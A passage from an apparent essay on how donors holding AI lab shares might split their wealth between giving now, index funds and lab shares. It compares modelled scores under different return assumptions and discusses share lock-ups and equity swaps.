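| Best split for that value of v | 1.64 | 1.28 |

A plain three-way split beats any one strategy alone in both columns. The proportion to give now is fairly stable, at 37% when v is 1.5, 32% if lab shares also triple, and 61% when v is 0.4. The proportion to keep in lab shares varies much more. In *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, Dickens asked whether a donor should put 1%, 5% or 100% into assets linked to their mission. In this example, the large donor should put about a third of the invested money into lab shares when returns are equal, all of it when lab shares triple, and none of it when v is 0.4.

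The formula also helps explain the gap between MacAskill's 5% by the end of 2029 and Carol N's 30% to 50%. Giving 5% first is right if lab shares rise about 43-fold in the boom while a dollar still does 1.5 units of good. With a tenfold rise, the right share to give first would be 16%. Both rises are within the range that MacAskill and Davidson expect, but a dollar would have to keep doing that much good while everyone else's fortune grew too. Even Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that donors can spread their bets to cover different futures.

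Cook and Corlouer spread grants over time for the same reason, and in their model returns on research diminish faster than a square root. A donor who is one of many gains less from splitting grants over time, because other donors have already funded the best projects in each period.

Some mixing is sensible at any size. In this example, lab shares lose at least 60% of their value in 60% of cases. A donor who has promised a charity half of today's value over two years, and keeps it all in lab shares, will probably break the promise. The promised sum is better kept in something safer than lab shares or an index fund, since the index fund also falls by a fifth in the slump.

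The lock-up limits how closely a holder can follow these plans, but it may lower their score only slightly. Suppose a large donor can sell only 45% of their shares, which is probably the most that Anthropic staff can sell by early 2027. At equal returns, the best plan is then to give about 34% now, put 11% in the index fund and keep the rest in lab shares. This plan scores 1.63, compared with 1.64 for a donor who can sell everything. With v at 0.4, the lock-up would lower the score more, because the best unrestricted plan then includes no lab shares.

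A trade like the one in Manifund's *Anthropic equity swap* (2025) would let someone who cannot sell any shares give now by exchanging them for another donor's cash. In the example, a holder who puts v at 0.4 and a cash donor who puts it at 1.5 would both think they had gained. But if the cash donor would have given the money away that year anyway, the swap doesn't change how much the field can spend now or later, only who chooses the grants. It brings giving forward only when the cash would otherwise have stayed invested.
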